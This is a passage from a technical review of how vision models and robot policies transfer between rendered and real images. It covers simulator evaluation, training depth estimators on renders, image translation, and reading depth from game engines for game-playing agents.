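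Averaged over three tasks, SIMPLER scored 0.056 with visual matching and 0.143 with random appearances. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.92 with matching and 0.78 without. But in the drawer-opening test, the simulator ranked the three policies correctly even without matching, although the weakest policy opened only two drawers. An unrealistic appearance can therefore ruin an agent's performance without changing the ranking, if it hurts every agent to a similar degree. It distorts the ranking when some policies are much more sensitive than others, as Octo-Base was.

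### Gift wrap and camera angles

Octo-Base was particularly sensitive to the look of the robot's arm. It never picked up the can with the simulator's original arm colours, but it succeeded 29% of the time with one of the recoloured arms. RT-1-X succeeded between 51% and 65% of the time with every arm.

Li and colleagues then checked this on a real robot by covering its arm in gift-wrapping paper. Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29% to zero, and RT-1-X's fell from 76% to 52%. The tests used an ordinary camera in a real room, so rendering could not have caused these failures. Neither the wrapped arm nor the untuned simulated arm resembles the arms in the training data. A policy that fails in a game may likewise be reacting to one unfamiliar object rather than to the rendered image as a whole.

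Camera angle mattered even more than appearance. In the simulator, an RT-1 policy trained without augmentation picked up the can in 92% of trials. Tilting the camera down reduced that to 5%, and tilting it up reduced it to 28%. New backgrounds (91% and 93%) and brighter or darker lighting (96% each) barely changed the result. Table textures had an intermediate effect that depended on the pattern. Across two versions of RT-1 and two tasks, plain new colours lowered success by 2 points on average and bold patterns by 24. The drops in real-world tests were nearly the same, at 4 and 25 points. Rotating the camera also caused a large loss in the paired tests of driving detectors.

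### Newer policies and newer simulators

The policies that Li and colleagues tested are now old. Most current policies are vision-language-action models, which are vision-language models trained further on robot recordings to output arm movements. Many also use a camera on the robot's wrist, and SIMPLER's pasted background does not work for a moving camera because the photograph shows the room from only one position.

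*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by reconstructing the whole room in 3D from a few minutes of video. *ReVeal* (2026) also starts from a handheld video of the workspace. Even with realistic reconstructions, Jain and colleagues found that simulated results tracked real ones too poorly to rank four recent policies. To find the cause, they combined real arm movements with simulated images, so that errors in the simulated physics could not affect the result. The test indicated that the visual mismatch was the main source of error. They suspect minor lighting differences and missing shadows between objects, which a person would hardly notice.

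Brief extra training on about 350 simulated demonstrations, from other rooms and tasks, largely solved the problem. The correlation with real results then averaged 0.9 and was at least 0.81 in each of the six test scenes. Scenes without textures also gave decent correlations after such training, though the full reconstructions remained the best. This fits the distinction between features and outputs, because a policy trained on rendered images can learn what its features look like on them.

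However, more training on simulated images can stop the test from separating good policies from bad ones. Jain and colleagues also trained the policies at length on LIBERO, a benchmark with the same simple renderer in which the object detectors in *VoLo* often failed. Nearly all of the policies then scored 90% to 95% there despite the simple graphics, although they ranged from poor to good on real robots.

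In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion about rendering. They ran three recent policies in nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated trials, using a realistic simulator without matching any textures. Progress on the tasks was strongly correlated between the two settings. When they replayed the same movements in both, the policy π₀ also attended to similar parts of the image, with a similarity score of 0.85 out of 1. But attention values are never negative, so even loosely related patterns can score well above zero. And with only three policies, the correlation must come largely from differences between tasks and conditions. The result doesn't contradict Jain and colleagues' finding, because a simulator can reproduce which tasks are hard and still rank two policies in the wrong order.

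*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators. It ran five recent policies on up to nine matched tasks in each simulator and on a real robot, then measured how well the simulated and real rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. REALM averaged 0.70, VLA-Arena 0.58 and SIMPLER 0.40. The paper attributes the differences to the simulators' visual and physical realism. That explanation is weakened by SIMPLER having the best agreement of the three, at 0.70, when the researchers altered only visual conditions such as blur and lighting. The gaps between the simulators are also weak evidence because, with only five policies, a random ordering would reach a rank correlation of 0.8 or more about 7% of the time.

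Absolute success rates are no easier to reproduce in simulation. *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* (2026) reports that one policy's success rate at putting a spoon on a towel was 42% on a real robot, 30% in SIMPLER and 50% in a newer simulator designed to look more real. The newer simulator's rate was closer to the real one, but it was too high rather than too low.

### When textures hardly mattered

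In June 2026, Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues reported a test in which visual matching made almost no difference (*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*). A simulated arm faces two pictures on a table and has to put a cube on the one the instruction describes, such as the person who is smiling more. Random choices would succeed half the time. The researchers ran three vision-language-action models with the simulator's default textures and again with SIMPLER's visual matching. Each cell gives the success rate before and after matching.

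| Model | Emotion | Attribute | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 48% → 48% | 52% → 51% | 86% → 89% | 62% → 64% |
| π₀ | 50% → 51% | 48% → 50% | 86% → 86% | 51% → 49% |
| Magma | 71% → 72% | 63% → 63% | 90% → 89% | 79% → 81% |

No score changed by more than 3 points. Five of the twelve pairs are close to 50%, where the model is already guessing and can't get much worse, so the other seven are more informative. With about 300 trials per score, the test could have missed a real effect of around 5 points.

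The models could also still move the cube with the default textures. None scored well below 50%, as a model would if it often dropped the cube away from both pictures. Octo-Base, by contrast, could not pick up a can until the simulated arm had the right colours.

The task probably explains part of the contrast. Kachaev and colleagues deliberately made the movement easy, so a small error in judging position would rarely matter, whereas opening a drawer requires placing the gripper on a narrow handle. Visual matching changed the table, arm and background, but presumably not the pictures the model had to tell apart. The models are also newer and larger than Octo-Base, which may make them more robust. The study did not vary these factors separately, so its result applies to choosing between pictures, not to precise grasping.

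The same models were more sensitive to the size of the pictures. When Kachaev and colleagues enlarged the tiles by 40%, OpenVLA's score on colour fell from 89% to 71% and π₀'s from 86% to 67%, while Magma's rose slightly. Dimming the lights by 30% lowered OpenVLA's score on shape from 64% to 54% and Magma's on emotion from 72% to 64%. An agent builder who checks only whether a game's textures look real could overlook changes in size and lighting that lower these models' scores much more.

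## Retraining studies: adding rendered images to the training data

Brief training on simulated images largely fixed the visual mismatch that had made robot policies unreliable in the PolaRiS simulator. Similarly, a developer whose depth estimator fails in a game can try training it on rendered images, with the engine's depth values as the correct answers. Depth researchers have trained on rendered images for years, but mostly to improve accuracy on photographs, so their results are only indirect evidence about games.

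### Training on *Grand Theft Auto V*

Haji-Esmaeili and Montazer (2018), in *Playing for Depth*, recorded nearly 200,000 frames of *Grand Theft Auto V*, with depth, by intercepting the game's drawing commands. They trained a network on these frames alone and tested it on NYU's photographs of rooms. Its AbsRel error was 0.22, while the best network they compared it with, which was trained on NYU itself, had 0.16. The comparison is only rough, because they do not explain how they matched the game's scale to the rooms.

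The training frames caused two problems for the network. Depths in the game run from half a metre to several kilometres, and a network trained on them without adjustment predicted nearly the same depth for a whole room. Normalising the data reduced this problem. The researchers had also turned off the game's motion blur and depth of field to get crisp images, and the network then failed on photographs that were mostly out of focus.

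### A loss that ignores scale and shift

One game covers few kinds of scene, so the next step was to combine datasets, but their depth labels are often incompatible. A laser scanner measures depth in metres, while a 3D film gives only the horizontal offset between the left and right images, which depends on an unknown camera set-up. Ranftl and colleagues solved this for their model, MiDaS, with a training loss that removes the scale and shift of depth maps before comparing them.

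The loss works on inverse depth. For each image, let t be the median of the values q, and let s be their average absolute distance from t. Each value becomes

q̂ = (q − t) / s.

The same calculation gives normalised values q̂\* for the true depth map. For an image with M pixels, the loss is then

L = (1/2M) Σ |q̂ − q̂\*|,

where the sum leaves out the 20% of pixels with the largest differences, since these may be errors in the labels. A second term rewards edges that match those in the true depth map.

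Three surfaces at 2, 4 and 10 m have inverse depths of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, which normalise to 1.875, 0 and −1.125. A 3D film of the same scene might give offsets of 30, 5 and −10 pixels, which normalise to the same three numbers, so the network can learn from both sources without conflict.

The loss also suits games. In the textbook depth buffer, inverse depth is a linear function of the stored value b, so 1 − b normalises to the same numbers whatever the nearest and farthest drawable distances are. A researcher could therefore train on a closed game's raw buffer without guessing either distance, though the network would still not learn depth in metres.

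Ranftl and colleagues trained on five sources, none of which contained game frames: web stereo images, web videos, 3D films, reconstructions from internet photographs, and recordings from an indoor depth camera. Training on all five improved scores on six test sets from other sources by an average of 22%, compared with training on the smallest source alone, which has only 3,600 images.

### How current estimators use rendered images

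Later researchers added rendered images to the mix, and some now use nothing else. The table gives the training data for five recent models.

| Model | Rendered images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | 595,000, for the teacher only | 62 million, labelled by the teacher |
| Depth Anything 3 (single-image model) | 20 datasets, for the teacher only | Unlabelled photographs, labelled by the teacher |
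| MoGe-2 | 16 of 24 datasets | 8 datasets |
| Depth Pro 2 | The main focus of its 19 datasets | Some of the 19 datasets |
| PXDepth | All | None |

The share of rendered data depends on how one counts. Renders make up about 26% of the frames in the training data for MoGe-2 (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), but about 44% of the images drawn during training, because the researchers sampled the rendered datasets more heavily. Researchers also differ on which datasets they call synthetic. Yang and colleagues count BlendedMVS, a dataset based on 3D reconstructions of real scenes, as synthetic, while Wang and colleagues count it as real.

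Renders are useful mainly because their depth labels are exact. Depth sensors often fail on glass and mirrors, and reconstructions from photographs miss thin structures. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of label quality by training two networks on the same photographs, one with the dataset's original depth labels and one with labels from their render-trained teacher. On DIODE, a test set of real rooms and outdoor scenes, the teacher's labels reduced AbsRel from 0.126 to 0.084. In another test, they added labelled photographs to their renders. The photographs made up only 5% of the training images, but their coarse labels visibly blurred fine detail in the predictions.

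### Sharp edges from renders, scale from photographs

Renders are not better training data in every respect, even though their labels are exact. Wang and colleagues trained a smaller version of MoGe-2 on three mixtures of data. For the third mixture, they used a model trained on renders to find and replace faulty depth labels in the photographs. The first two score columns are for depth in metres, and a higher edge score means sharper boundaries.

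| Training data | AbsRel | Threshold accuracy | AbsRel after scale alignment | Edge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renders only | 0.217 | 65.0% | 0.090 | 13.3 |
| Renders and photographs, original labels | 0.158 | 75.7% | 0.084 | 10.3 |
| Renders and photographs, corrected labels | 0.165 | 72.8% | 0.082 | 12.5 |

Training on renders alone produced the sharpest edges but the worst estimates in metres. Adding photographs reduced the error in metres by 27% but the error after scale alignment by only 7%, so the photographs mainly improved scale.

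Lin and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained a version of Depth Anything 3 to predict depth in metres. Using labels based on the render-trained teacher's predictions made its depth maps sharper but increased its error on KITTI (AbsRel) from 0.067 to 0.086.

Accurate scale matters more than sharp edges when an agent has to decide whether a Minecraft block is within 4.5 m, and less when it has to find a gap in a fence. But both studies measured metric accuracy on photographs, where training on photographs would be expected to help. A model trained on photographs may learn the real sizes of trees and doors, which could make it misjudge scale in a game.

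### Models trained on renders still fail on renders

If models made errors on game frames mainly because renders differ from photographs, a model trained to estimate depth only from renders should do well on other renders. Yang and colleagues' experiments provide a test. They trained the same large network on each of their five synthetic datasets separately, then on all five together. The table gives AbsRel on two sets of photographs and on Sintel, the animated fantasy film.

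| Training data | KITTI | NYU | Sintel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersim (rooms) | 0.086 | 0.054 | 0.550 |
| IRS (rooms) | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.435 |
| TartanAir (varied scenes) | 0.094 | 0.063 | 0.618 |
| Virtual KITTI 2 (streets) | 0.102 | 0.127 | 0.887 |
| BlendedMVS (reconstructed scenes) | 0.088 | 0.069 | 0.538 |
| All five | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.516 |

Every version had much higher error on the rendered film than on the photographs. Sintel's wide range of depths probably inflates AbsRel, but threshold accuracy follows the same pattern. The network trained on all five datasets placed 73% of pixels within the threshold on Sintel, compared with 94% on KITTI and 98% on NYU.

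Virtual KITTI 2 consists of rendered copies of KITTI's streets, yet the network trained on it had the highest error on KITTI. Even a network trained only on rendered rooms did better. Virtual KITTI 2 has 20,000 images of a few streets, making it the smallest and probably the least varied of the five datasets, so variety may matter more than a close match to the test scenes.

Each of these networks started from a DINOv2 encoder pretrained on real-world images, so photographs still played a part in their training. When Yang and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with another encoder, BEiT, and trained on all five datasets, the error on Sintel rose from 0.516 to 0.777. The experiment therefore shows that learning depth from renders is not enough for accuracy on an unfamiliar render, but it does not rule out that the photographs used in pretraining contributed to the error.

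Newer models that also trained on renders have the same problem. Hu and colleagues tested Depth Pro 2 without alignment and supplied the true focal length. It placed 98% of pixels within the threshold on KITTI, but only 60% on Sintel and 21% on *Spring*, another animated film. Part of the *Spring* result may come from the film's scale, since an animator can make a house any size. When the model had to estimate the focal length itself, its score on *Spring* rose to 37%. A correct focal length should help if the objects have realistic sizes, so the rise suggests that the model was misjudging their sizes and that two errors partly cancelled.

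MoGe-2 is a closer test because its training data included GTA-SfM, a dataset of frames from *Grand Theft Auto V*. On the OmniWorld-Game benchmark, about four in ten of its pixels still fell outside the threshold after rescaling. It was the best of the nine models tested, so its training may have helped, but training on one game did not make it accurate on the others.

### Coverage as a better explanation

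These results fit a different explanation, that a model does well when its training data covers the styles, scenes and cameras in the test, whether or not the images are photographs. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, a model called MapAnything placed 97% of pixels within the threshold on *Spring*, while most other models scored below 35%. On *Sintel*, also an animated film, MapAnything scored only 20%. It had almost certainly trained on *Spring*, since Hu and colleagues note that some of the models they compared had seen some of the test sets.

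More varied photographs can also improve accuracy on renders. Yang and colleagues trained a small network with 11 million photographs from one collection, then trained another for the same number of steps with 62 million from eight collections. The wider mix reduced AbsRel on Sintel from 0.588 to 0.491, though it also contained more distinct images. Adding any one of the eight collections to the rendered training data had raised the error on Sintel, but adding all eight lowered it. Threshold accuracy on Sintel barely changed in the single-collection tests, so the higher error there probably came from large errors on a small share of pixels.

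Yang and colleagues also built a test that includes cartoons, paintings and computer-generated pictures. For each picture, a model judges which of two marked points is nearer. Their small model was right 90.8% of the time on these pictures after training only on renders, and 98.4% after training on the teacher-labelled photographs. So training on photographs improved its judgement of pictures that are not photographs. However, the test is much easier than measuring distance, because the points in many pairs differ greatly in depth.

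*FocusAnchor* (2026) provides similar evidence from a model that estimates depth from several images of a scene, each focused at a different distance. The model trained only on NYU photographs, yet its AbsRel error on rendered Infinigen scenes was 16% lower than that of a competitor trained on two rendered datasets. However, it builds on an existing depth model that may have learned from renders, and games do not normally supply images focused at several distances.

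The range of distances in the training images also matters. *FlowMoDE* (2026) trained only on rendered rooms with nearby surfaces, and reports that this can blur the edges of distant regions. An agent crossing open country in a game could run into the same problem.

The evidence for the coverage explanation is still mostly indirect, because *Sintel* and *Spring* are films and these studies did not vary style, scene and camera separately. The explanation is plausible for Minecraft, though, because none of the datasets that Lin and colleagues list for the Depth Anything 3 teacher comes from a world made of one-metre cubes. Adding more rendered rooms and streets of the same kind may therefore help little in Minecraft.

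### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation adds variety to the training data without requiring new scenes. A program renders each training scene many times with random textures, colours and lights, but keeps the shapes and the camera fixed, so the correct depths don't change. The network can no longer rely on the look of particular surfaces and has to use cues that stay the same, such as outlines and the points where objects touch the ground. Ideally, the network can then handle an unfamiliar game as it would another random variation.

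Haji-Esmaeili and Montazer used a mild form of this in *Grand Theft Auto V*. They sped up the game's day and changed its weather automatically, so the same places appeared at midday and midnight, in sunshine and fog. They did not train a second network without these changes, so their results do not show how much the variation helped.

Related experiments suggest that added training data can help if it includes the way the test images differ from the original photographs. Training on photographs repainted in random styles made ResNet-50 rely much more on shape, and training on rotated images made a depth network less sensitive to camera roll. But in Lindström and colleagues' tests, training with generic noise and blur did not help the detector FCOS3D on neural renders, while training on images with the renders' specific flaws did.

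Minecraft is well suited to domain randomisation because players have made many texture packs and shaders that change the world's look without moving a block. A script could replay one camera path under dozens of them, and the recorded depth would be the same each time. The MineNavi experiment did this with three graphics settings, but trained a separate network on each. Training one network on two of the settings and testing it on the third would show whether varied training images help a network handle an unfamiliar style.

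Randomizing the textures of rendered streets does not add new shapes, so the training data would still contain no floating blocks. If the field of view also varies, the network needs either the focal length as an input or labels adjusted for focal length as in *Metric3D*.

Randomisation can also remove useful information. If tree heights varied at random between 3 and 30 m in training, the network would learn to ignore tree height. Minecraft's short oaks would no longer mislead it, but it would also lose a cue that works well on photographs of real trees.

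### Specialising in one game and the cost on photographs

A developer who needs a model for only one game can fine-tune it on that game. This requires access to the engine's depth data only while collecting training frames, not when the agent plays. The detector in VistaWise needed only 471 labelled frames, but that figure does not apply to depth estimation, which requires a prediction for every pixel.

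Training on a single dataset can bring large gains on that dataset. Ranftl and colleagues compared MiDaS, which had not trained on KITTI, with a network trained only on KITTI. On KITTI's street scenes, 5.5% of the specialist's pixels exceeded the error threshold, compared with 23.9% for MiDaS. The specialist did worse than MiDaS on NYU's indoor scenes, where the figures were 33.3% and 9.6%.

Fine-tuning can cause a similar loss in a model that starts out more general. Ranftl and colleagues trained a network on their smallest source, which is varied and carefully selected, then fine-tuned it separately on each of the other four. Each time, average performance on the six test sets got 10% to 21% worse. After fine-tuning on the indoor recordings, the network did 32% better on NYU but 73% worse on KITTI. All of this training data was real, so games are not the only training data that can reduce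 accuracy on other photographs.

Mixing old data with new is a common way to limit the loss. Zhou and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned two models on game frames. The table compares their approach with other ways of adding rendered images.

| Approach | Rendered data | Result on games or other renders | Result on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider set of renders (Lin and colleagues) | 20 datasets instead of 5 | Not part of this comparison | Threshold accuracy rose from 91.9% to 92.9% |
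| Game frames mixed with original data (Zhou and colleagues) | Part of OmniWorld-Game | AbsRel fell on Sintel; no game frames in the depth tests | Four errors fell; two rose, by 10% and 29% |
| Depth training on game frames only (OriginLab) | 17,799 frames from ten games | AbsRel of 0.050 on games, against 0.064 for Lotus | Better than Lotus on KITTI, worse on NYU |
| Detectors and a map model fine-tuned partly on neural renders (Lindström and colleagues) | Renders for about 16% of training images | mAP rose by 2 to 10 points on renders | mAP changed by between +0.4 and −3.5 points |

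None of these four studies tests the same depth estimator on both its target game and photographs, before and after fine-tuning. OriginLab comes closest, but it compared its model with other models, not with an earlier version of the same one. The table therefore cannot show which approach gives the most accuracy in a game for a given loss of accuracy on photographs.

Worse performance on photographs does not matter for many agents, such as a Minecraft agent, which never receives them. The developer can also keep a copy of the original model for other work. A greater risk is that the retrained model becomes too specialised to the graphics it was trained on. In the MineNavi experiment, a network trained with one shader had three times the error when the game returned to standard graphics, so installing a new texture pack could undo much of the benefit of retraining.

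A model that has to handle both games and photographs also needs the focal length. Without it, the network can only get the scale right in both by recognising which images come from the game, so it may apply the wrong scale to a game that looks like a photograph.

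## Changing the input: image translation, better rendering and engine depth

A developer who cannot retrain a vision model, perhaps because it runs only on another company's servers, can change the input instead. The options are to make the game's frames look like photographs through image translation, improve the graphics, use depth data from the engine, or correct for the camera. Most of the evidence comes from sim-to-real work, where researchers apply such methods to training data and speed hardly matters. An agent in a game needs the methods to be fast enough to run on each frame as it plays.

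### Repainting frames without matching pairs

An image translator is a network trained to redraw an image in another style while keeping its content. Training is easier with matching pairs of images, but no photograph matches a Minecraft frame. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which needs only a set of images in each style.

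CycleGAN trains two translators together. In a game, G would turn frames into photographs and F would turn photographs into frames. Each translator has an opponent, called a discriminator, that tries to tell its output from real examples. For a game frame x, a photograph y and a discriminator D that outputs the probability that an image is a real photograph, the adversarial loss is

L_adv = E[log D(y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x)))],

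where E is the average over images. D learns to raise this number and G to lower it. If D gives translated frames a probability of 0.2, the second term is log 0.8 ≈ −0.22. Once G improves enough for D to give them 0.5, the term falls to −0.69.

This loss does not tie the output to the input, so G could return the same convincing photograph for every frame. Zhu and colleagues saw a failure of this kind in a test that turned street photographs into label maps. With the adversarial loss alone, the network drew the same map for every photograph. They therefore added a cycle-consistency loss, which requires a translation there and back to restore the original:

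L_cyc = E[‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁] + E[‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁],

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute pixel differences. The full loss is the adversarial loss for both translators plus 10 times L_cyc.

*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) notes that a developer who translates training images can discard the translator before deployment, but one who translates incoming images has to keep it running. In *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018), a driving policy that learned from simulated labels and image translation drove a real car for more than 3 km without intervention. An agent that feeds game frames to a photograph-trained model needs translation in the opposite direction, from render to photograph, while it runs.

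*Effects of Sim2Real Image Translation on Lane Keeping Assist System* (2022) converted CARLA's camera frames to look real while testing a lane-keeping system in the simulator. When Lim and colleagues made their simulator's renders look like photographs, driving detectors recovered less than a third of the accuracy they had lost.

### How a translator can corrupt depth

Neither of CycleGAN's losses measures how far away objects are. The cycle loss measures only whether F undoes G's changes, so if G makes every block 10% taller and F restores their original height, that loss is zero. A depth estimator that estimates distance from a block's height would then place a block 4 m away at 3.6 m.

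The adversarial loss can even encourage such changes. If trees fill the top of the frame more often in the photographs than in the game, the discriminator can use that difference to spot translated frames, and G can make its frames harder to spot by painting trees in the sky. *HyPER-GAN* (Pasios and Nikolaidis, 2026) lists vegetation in the sky among the known errors of translators. An agent that relies on depth estimated from such a frame might steer around a tree that does not exist.

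Minecraft's cubes pose a further problem, because a translator that keeps them leaves shapes in the frames that photographs lack, while one that rounds them off changes the geometry the agent needs. CycleGAN would probably keep the cubes and add bark and leaf textures, since Zhu and colleagues had little success using it to change shapes. When they tried to turn dogs into cats, the network barely altered the picture.

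Lee, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Domain-Transferred Synthetic Data Generation for Improving Monocular Depth Estimation*, tested CycleGAN on depth estimation. They trained one network on 10,000 Unreal Engine images of rooms and another on translated versions of the same images, then compared both with laser measurements in five real rooms. Translation reduced the error in four of the five, by between 0.5 and 13 percentage points. But the network trained on translated images still had an average error of 52% to 87% of the true distance, where predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 100%. The translator also invented textures on blank walls. These could hurt an agent that receives translated frames, because painted patterns can make current depth models predict relief on flat surfaces.

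Cheng, Saggu and colleagues (2020) added two losses in *S3Net* to limit the damage. The first penalises a translation if a second network gives a pixel a different label, such as road or car, after translation. The second penalises a translation if its pixels do not move between frames as the simulator recorded. Cheng and colleagues report that the translated images were then largely free of artefacts. The first loss would catch a tree in the sky, but neither would necessarily catch false relief on a wall, because the wall is still a wall and its pattern can move correctly.

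### Translation compared with mixing the data

Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Decluttering*, tested whether translating images improves on training a depth network on a mix of photographs and renders. They used 500 labelled photographs and 5,000 renders for rooms, and 1,000 photographs and 10,630 renders for streets. Their translator made photographs look like renders, both in training and at test time. A game agent needs the opposite translation, from renders to photographs, but both move each incoming image towards the kind that dominated the depth network's training. The table gives AbsRel on photographs.

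| Method | NYU rooms | KITTI streets |
|---|---|---|
| Renders only | 0.299 | 0.291 |
| Photographs only | 0.222 | 0.155 |
| Photographs and renders mixed | 0.200 | 0.152 |
| Mixed, with photographs translated | 0.226 | 0.156 |
| T²Net, the best of three earlier translation methods | 0.202 | 0.151 |
| Translation, with clutter removed and filled in | 0.186 | 0.143 |

Translation alone did slightly worse than mixing, and T²Net only matched mixing. The method in the last row also finds regions that the depth network handles poorly, erases about 15% of the image and paints in something simpler. Zhao, Kong and colleagues argue that ordinary translators change colour and texture, while much of the difficulty comes from objects that the renders lack. These are small networks from 2020, and the depth network was trained alongside the translator, so the result may not carry over to a large, frozen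 model.

The interface is the most obvious clutter in a game frame, and removing it may not require a neural network. Minecraft's Java Edition hides the item bar, hearts and hand at the press of a key, but an agent that reads its health from the screen would then need a second copy of the frame with the interface visible.

### Diffusion models guided by engine data

Many engines store several values for each pixel while drawing a frame, including depth, surface direction and material. *Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement* (2021) extracted these values from *Grand Theft Auto V* and gave them to an image translation model along with the picture, so the model relied less on the picture alone to infer what each region contained.

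Lu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuralSRender*, gave similar maps to a diffusion model, which produces video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The method works as follows:

1. For each frame, the simulator exports five maps: base colour, depth, surface direction, and how metallic and how rough each surface is.
2. A small network learns to feed these maps into a pretrained video generator, using rendered videos for which the maps are exact.
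3. The researchers freeze that network and adapt the generator's style on real driving videos. The maps for these videos are only estimates, and freezing stops their errors from spoiling what the network has learned.
4. The generator then turns new maps, plus a text description of the weather and time of day, into realistic video.

Lu and colleagues trained one object detector on raw CARLA renders and another on translated versions, then tested both on real driving images. Translation raised AP50 from 35.1 to 40.6. AP50 is a form of average precision that counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true box by at least half. This is a clear gain, but it is for transfer from simulation to real images, and only the training data was translated.

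In a control test where the generator received only the depth map, AP50 fell to 30.9, below the score for raw renders. The detector learned from CARLA's original box labels, which become wrong if the translator turns a car into something else or redraws its outline. To measure changes in geometry, Lu and colleagues ran a depth estimator on each video before and after translation. The average difference was 0.060 with the depth map alone and 0.032 with all five maps. They suggest that a single depth map represents near and far parts of an outdoor scene poorly. Their comparison uses relative depth, so it would not detect a uniform change of scale.

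Most of these systems are too slow for live play. The table combines timings from Lu and colleagues with those that Pasios and Nikolaidis collected.

| Translator | Resolution | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSRender | 1280 × 704 | 0.6 |
| *Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement* | 957 × 526 | 2 |
| CARLA2Real | 960 × 540 | just over 2 |
| *REGEN* (2025) | 1920 × 1080 | 11 |
| HyPER-GAN | 1920 × 1080 | 79 |

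NeuralSRender takes over two minutes to process each 81-frame clip. HyPER-GAN takes about 13 milliseconds per frame on a high-end graphics card and needs only the finished picture as input, so it could run while an agent plays. It gets its speed by imitating the output of a slower translator. To make it less likely to copy that translator's mistakes, Pasios and Nikolaidis also had its discriminator compare small patches of its output with similar patches of real photographs. They report better realism without much loss of content, but a picture can keep all its cars and trees and still cause a depth estimator to produce the wrong distances.

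### More realistic rendering

A developer who controls the graphics settings can make frames more realistic when rendering them, with less risk of inventing objects. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps robots by training a vision-language-action model entirely in simulation at three graphics settings, then testing it on a real two-armed robot. The low setting had no ray tracing. The medium setting used ray tracing with four light samples per pixel. The high setting used 32 samples per pixel, followed light through more bounces and removed the remaining grain. The table gives success rates on the real robot, calculated from the published counts, with 260 trials per cell, or 520 for the cup.

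| Task | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 13% | 46% | 50% |
| Place a cup on a coaster | 15% | 23% | 41% |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 0% | 8% | 12% |
| Stack two bowls | 42% | 55% | 63% |
| Pick up two bottles | 6% | 19% | 24% |
| Average | 15% | 30% | 38% |

Ray tracing doubled the average success rate. Jin and colleagues call the improvement from medium to high rendering quality marginal. That is fair for the bell, but success on the cup rose by 18 points. Four samples per pixel leave visible grain, so part of that gain may come from cleaner images rather than more accurate lighting.

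Geometry mattered too. In a separate comparison, varying only the table's height by up to 3 cm during training raised average success from 7% to 27%, while varying only the lighting raised it to 13%.

These policies learned from renders and worked on a real robot. It is less certain that better graphics help a photograph-trained model in a game, because the earlier tests of realism, including visual matching in robot simulators, gave mixed results. Ray tracing can run in real time on a suitable graphics card, and Minecraft players can install shaders. Neither changes Minecraft's cubes or the field of view, and a developer who works from someone else's video stream cannot use either.

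### Giving the agent depth instead of colour

If the agent's policy receives a depth map instead of a colour image, textures and lighting no longer reach it directly. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Manipulation as in Simulation* to move robot policies from simulation to reality. Real depth cameras leave holes at glass and thin objects and add errors elsewhere, so the team built camera depth models, which take the colour image and the camera's raw depth and output a clean depth map in metres. To train these models, the team recorded the typical faults of seven cameras, taught networks to imitate them, and added the imitated faults to exact depth from renders.

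The policies learned only from clean simulated depth. In the kitchen task, the robot put a bowl into a microwave and closed the door. In the canteen task, it cleared away a fork and a plate. The table shows results with one camera, the RealSense D435. The AbsRel column comes from a separate set of images recorded with the same type of camera.

| Depth given to the policy | AbsRel | Kitchen | Canteen |
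|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.071 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Cleaned by the model for this camera | 0.031 | 26 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Cleaned by the model for another camera | 0.022 | 14 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Cleaning the depth raised the robot's success rate from zero to about what it was in simulation. But the model with the lowest depth error was not the best for the robot. With it, the robot picked up the fork in all 30 canteen trials but never picked up the plate. An average over all pixels can hide an error on the few that matter, such as those on the rim of a thin plate. A depth estimator's benchmark score therefore doesn't reliably predict how well an agent will act with it.

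The whole process took 0.15 seconds per frame, which is fast enough for slow tasks. A game has no depth camera, so the depth has to come from the engine or from an estimator. Engine depth needs no cleaning, but an estimator works from the rendered frame, which brings back the original problem. Depth alone also leaves out information that some games require. Iron ore and plain stone are identical cubes in Minecraft, so an agent mining with only depth could not tell them apart.

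### Reading depth and positions from the engine

The most accurate way to fix distance errors is to read depth from the engine instead of estimating it from the image. This is straightforward in an open engine such as Unreal Engine, where Lee and colleagues captured depth with AirSim, a simulator plug-in that can return it with each image. For a closed game, a tool such as ReShade can read the depth buffer, and the developer converts the stored values to distances with the formula given at the start. Reading one buffer adds little delay, so the method can run in real time.

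The developer also has to check which distance the tool returns. AirSim can measure along the camera's forward axis or along the line of sight to each pixel. Lee and colleagues chose the second, which is about 21% longer at the corners of their images.

A programming interface can also supply the positions of objects, so the agent can calculate distances without an image, focal length or detector. Suppose a Minecraft character stands at height 64, with its eyes at 65.62, and the interface reports an iron block whose centre is 4 m ahead at height 64.5. The distance from the eyes to the block's centre is √(4² + 1.12²) ≈ 4.2 m, which is within the default reach of 4.5 m.

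An interface can give an agent a greater advantage than a depth buffer. A depth buffer covers only surfaces in view and may omit glass and water, and the agent must still recognise what it sees. An interface may also reveal ore buried in rock. This kind of access made diamonds much easier to find in *EviCraft*.

Both require access that many games do not offer. Online games often ban tools that read internal data, because human players could use them to cheat. Results obtained with this access are also weaker evidence about agents limited to pixels. For example, the Gemini agents that defeated Minecraft's dragon did so without seeing the game.

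### Correcting for a known field of view

The simplest correction requires only the game's field of view setting, which determines the focal length for a given frame size. If the depth model accepts a focal length, the developer enters it. Otherwise, the developer rescales the predicted depths, which corrects the estimated distance to the Minecraft block in the earlier example from 6 m to 4 m.

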